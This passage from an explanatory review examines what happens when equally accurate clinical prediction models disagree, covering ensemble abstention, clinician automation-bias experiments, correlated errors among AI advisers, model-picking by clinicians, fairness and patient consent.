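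In both tests, accuracy was close to 100% when the members agreed and close to chance when they split evenly. Disagreement can mark patients unlike those in the training data, as Zuin and Veloso infer, but not always, since models A and B disagree about half of the patients used to build them. Agreement was less reliable in the five-hospital study of Covid-19 deaths, where about one in seven unanimous forecasts was wrong. If few patients die, a unanimous forecast of survival will usually be right whatever the models have learned.

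Another of their projects shows how an error shared by several models can escape notice. They built an ensemble that detected Covid-19 from routine blood counts with an AUC of 0.917. Medical experts asked whether the models could tell Covid-19 from other respiratory infections, so the researchers tested them on 11,116 blood counts from 2019, taken from people tested for influenza and other viruses before the pandemic reached Brazil. Models trained only on Covid-19 data wrongly classified some of these people as positive. Including other viruses in the training data improved the results.

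### How clinicians respond when a model abstains

Estimates of how well an abstaining ensemble will work usually assume that when it abstains, clinicians do as well as they would without any software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

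Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. For half of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one of the three diseases. One group of clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, a message that the model deferred to the clinician replaced the wrong predictions. The table covers only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was in question.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
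|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only two points among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

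The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the change. After collecting the data, the researchers also found a problem with case selection. The test made abstention look better than it would in practice, because the system used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. An ensemble that abstains when its members disagree would still show the errors they share.

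*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on 15 artificial breast imaging cases with AI risk estimates. Their management decisions were correct 84.0% of the time when the AI's estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it did not. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly differed (90.7% and 89.3%), but the published percentages imply that early-stage residents' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. Less experienced clinicians may therefore be both the most likely to need a second model's estimate and the least able to judge which model is right.

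### Several AI advisers at once

Both studies gave clinicians one AI opinion at a time. A literature search found no experiment in which clinicians made treatment decisions after seeing conflicting predictions from several equally good models. The closest evidence comes from other fields.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that conflict between advisers can improve decisions by reducing blind trust in any one of them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested several AI advisers on non-medical tasks. They trained a random forest and kept the 30 to 36 trees that classified exactly 35 of 50 test cases correctly. Participants got advice from one, three or five of these trees. They relied on the advice more when the trees agreed, but disagreement did not necessarily improve their decisions.

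Whether consensus deserves that trust depends on how independent the advisers are. If five models are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they will all agree on a yes-or-no question only about 17% of the time, but when they do, they will be right almost 99% of the time. Five copies of one model always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) makes this point with theory and simulations. Advisers with correlated errors disagree less often, so their agreement can mislead.

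A hospital could also measure whether the choice of model affects treatment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in which college admissions reviewers saw scores from one of two equally accurate models, assigned at random. Any systematic difference in their decisions must then come from the choice of model. A hospital could do the same with two validated models and compare how often clinicians treat similar patients under each.

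### Letting the clinician pick

Kobylińska and colleagues suggested giving clinicians several models, partly because one may work better for an unusual patient. But clinicians who see the predictions before choosing a model can pick the one that supports a decision they have already made. For a patient with only sign A, model A predicts 40% and model B predicts 12%, so a clinician could cite a validated model to justify either treating or not treating.

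Picking between the two risks also worsens calibration. If clinicians always chose the higher risk, the predictions for the 200 patients would add up to 66 events. If they always chose the lower, they would add up to 38. The actual number was 52, which matches the total predicted by each model on its own.

A rule fixed in advance avoids this problem. A hospital might decide to use one model for patients under 50 and another for everyone else. Together, the rule and the two models form a single prediction model, which researchers can validate. Experts can also reject a model for all patients before anyone uses it. In a steel factory where Zuin and Veloso tested their ensemble, metallurgists rejected models that implied adding enough carbon to change the type of steel.

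Clinicians have better ways to take an individual patient into account. If the patient dreads surgery, the clinician should raise the decision threshold, not look for a model that predicts a lower risk. If the clinician knows something the models leave out, such as frailty, the clinician has reason to adjust the estimate openly and record why.

Clinicians' preferences between models are also hard to interpret. Vallon and colleagues asked six clinicians to compare their two prostate cancer models for 216 patients, 36 per clinician. For each patient, the clinician saw charts of how much each variable had contributed to the two predictions and picked the better model, without knowing how the models differed. These choices can show which model's explanations clinicians find more convincing, but not which model predicts survival more accurately.

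### Arbitrary treatment and consent

Suppose two people each have only sign A. One goes to a hospital that uses model A and gets treatment, and the other goes to a hospital that uses model B and doesn't. Neither hospital can defend its decision by saying that its model is more accurate.

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument that such decisions are unfair because the procedure is arbitrary, whatever the outcome. It also describes the philosophers Creel and Hellman's narrower view that an applicant rejected under one employer's arbitrary criteria can still find a job elsewhere, unless all employers buy the same software and so reject the same people.

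In medicine, there are reasons both for and against having hospitals use different models. If every hospital used model B, a patient with only sign A could not get treatment by asking for a second opinion, but if hospitals used different models, treatment would depend on where people lived. Using both signs is better than either arrangement, so a hospital should look for missing information before it debates whether to use the same model as other hospitals.

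Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 US adults about eight situations. The two medical ones were detecting tumours in images and giving people access to preventive care. Each participant considered one situation, learned that a second, equally good model sometimes disagreed with the first, and chose between pairs of ways to resolve the conflict. Participants chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairings that offered one, and a random decision in 27.9% of the pairings that offered that. Keeping the original model's answer was also generally unpopular. The preference for an expert was stronger when the stakes were high.

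Learning about the conflict did not significantly change how fair participants thought the system was overall. They became slightly more doubtful about its outcomes and slightly more comfortable with using it. But the situations were hypothetical, and no one learned that their own result depended on the model. The survey also had only about 45 people per situation, too few to conclude much about any one medical use.

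The dislike of random decisions conflicts with some philosophers' view that a lottery is the fairest response. A lottery makes more sense when treatment is scarce, as in the care programme that Jain and colleagues studied. When there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it, drawing lots would mean treating some patients whose 20% risk is below the 25% threshold at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

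For the few people on whom models still conflict after reconciliation, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using the prediction most favourable to the person. In medicine, it is often unclear which prediction is favourable. A higher predicted risk of ovarian cancer can lead to a life-saving operation or to needlessly extensive surgery.

Patients can more easily decide for themselves if they know that the models disagree, but the literature search found no study of consent in this situation. A patient who agrees to treatment after hearing of a 40% risk might have refused if told that an equally good model gives 12%. The patient with suspected thrombosis whose estimates were 3% and 36% had less need to know, because either figure would have led to a scan.

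A hospital could therefore promise to tell patients whenever another near-optimal model would change the recommended treatment, but it would first have to specify which models count. If it counted every near-optimal model, nearly everyone might get the warning, judging by the sleep apnoea data of Watson-Daniels and colleagues. The warning would be more useful if the hospital counted only models it had validated and seriously considered using.
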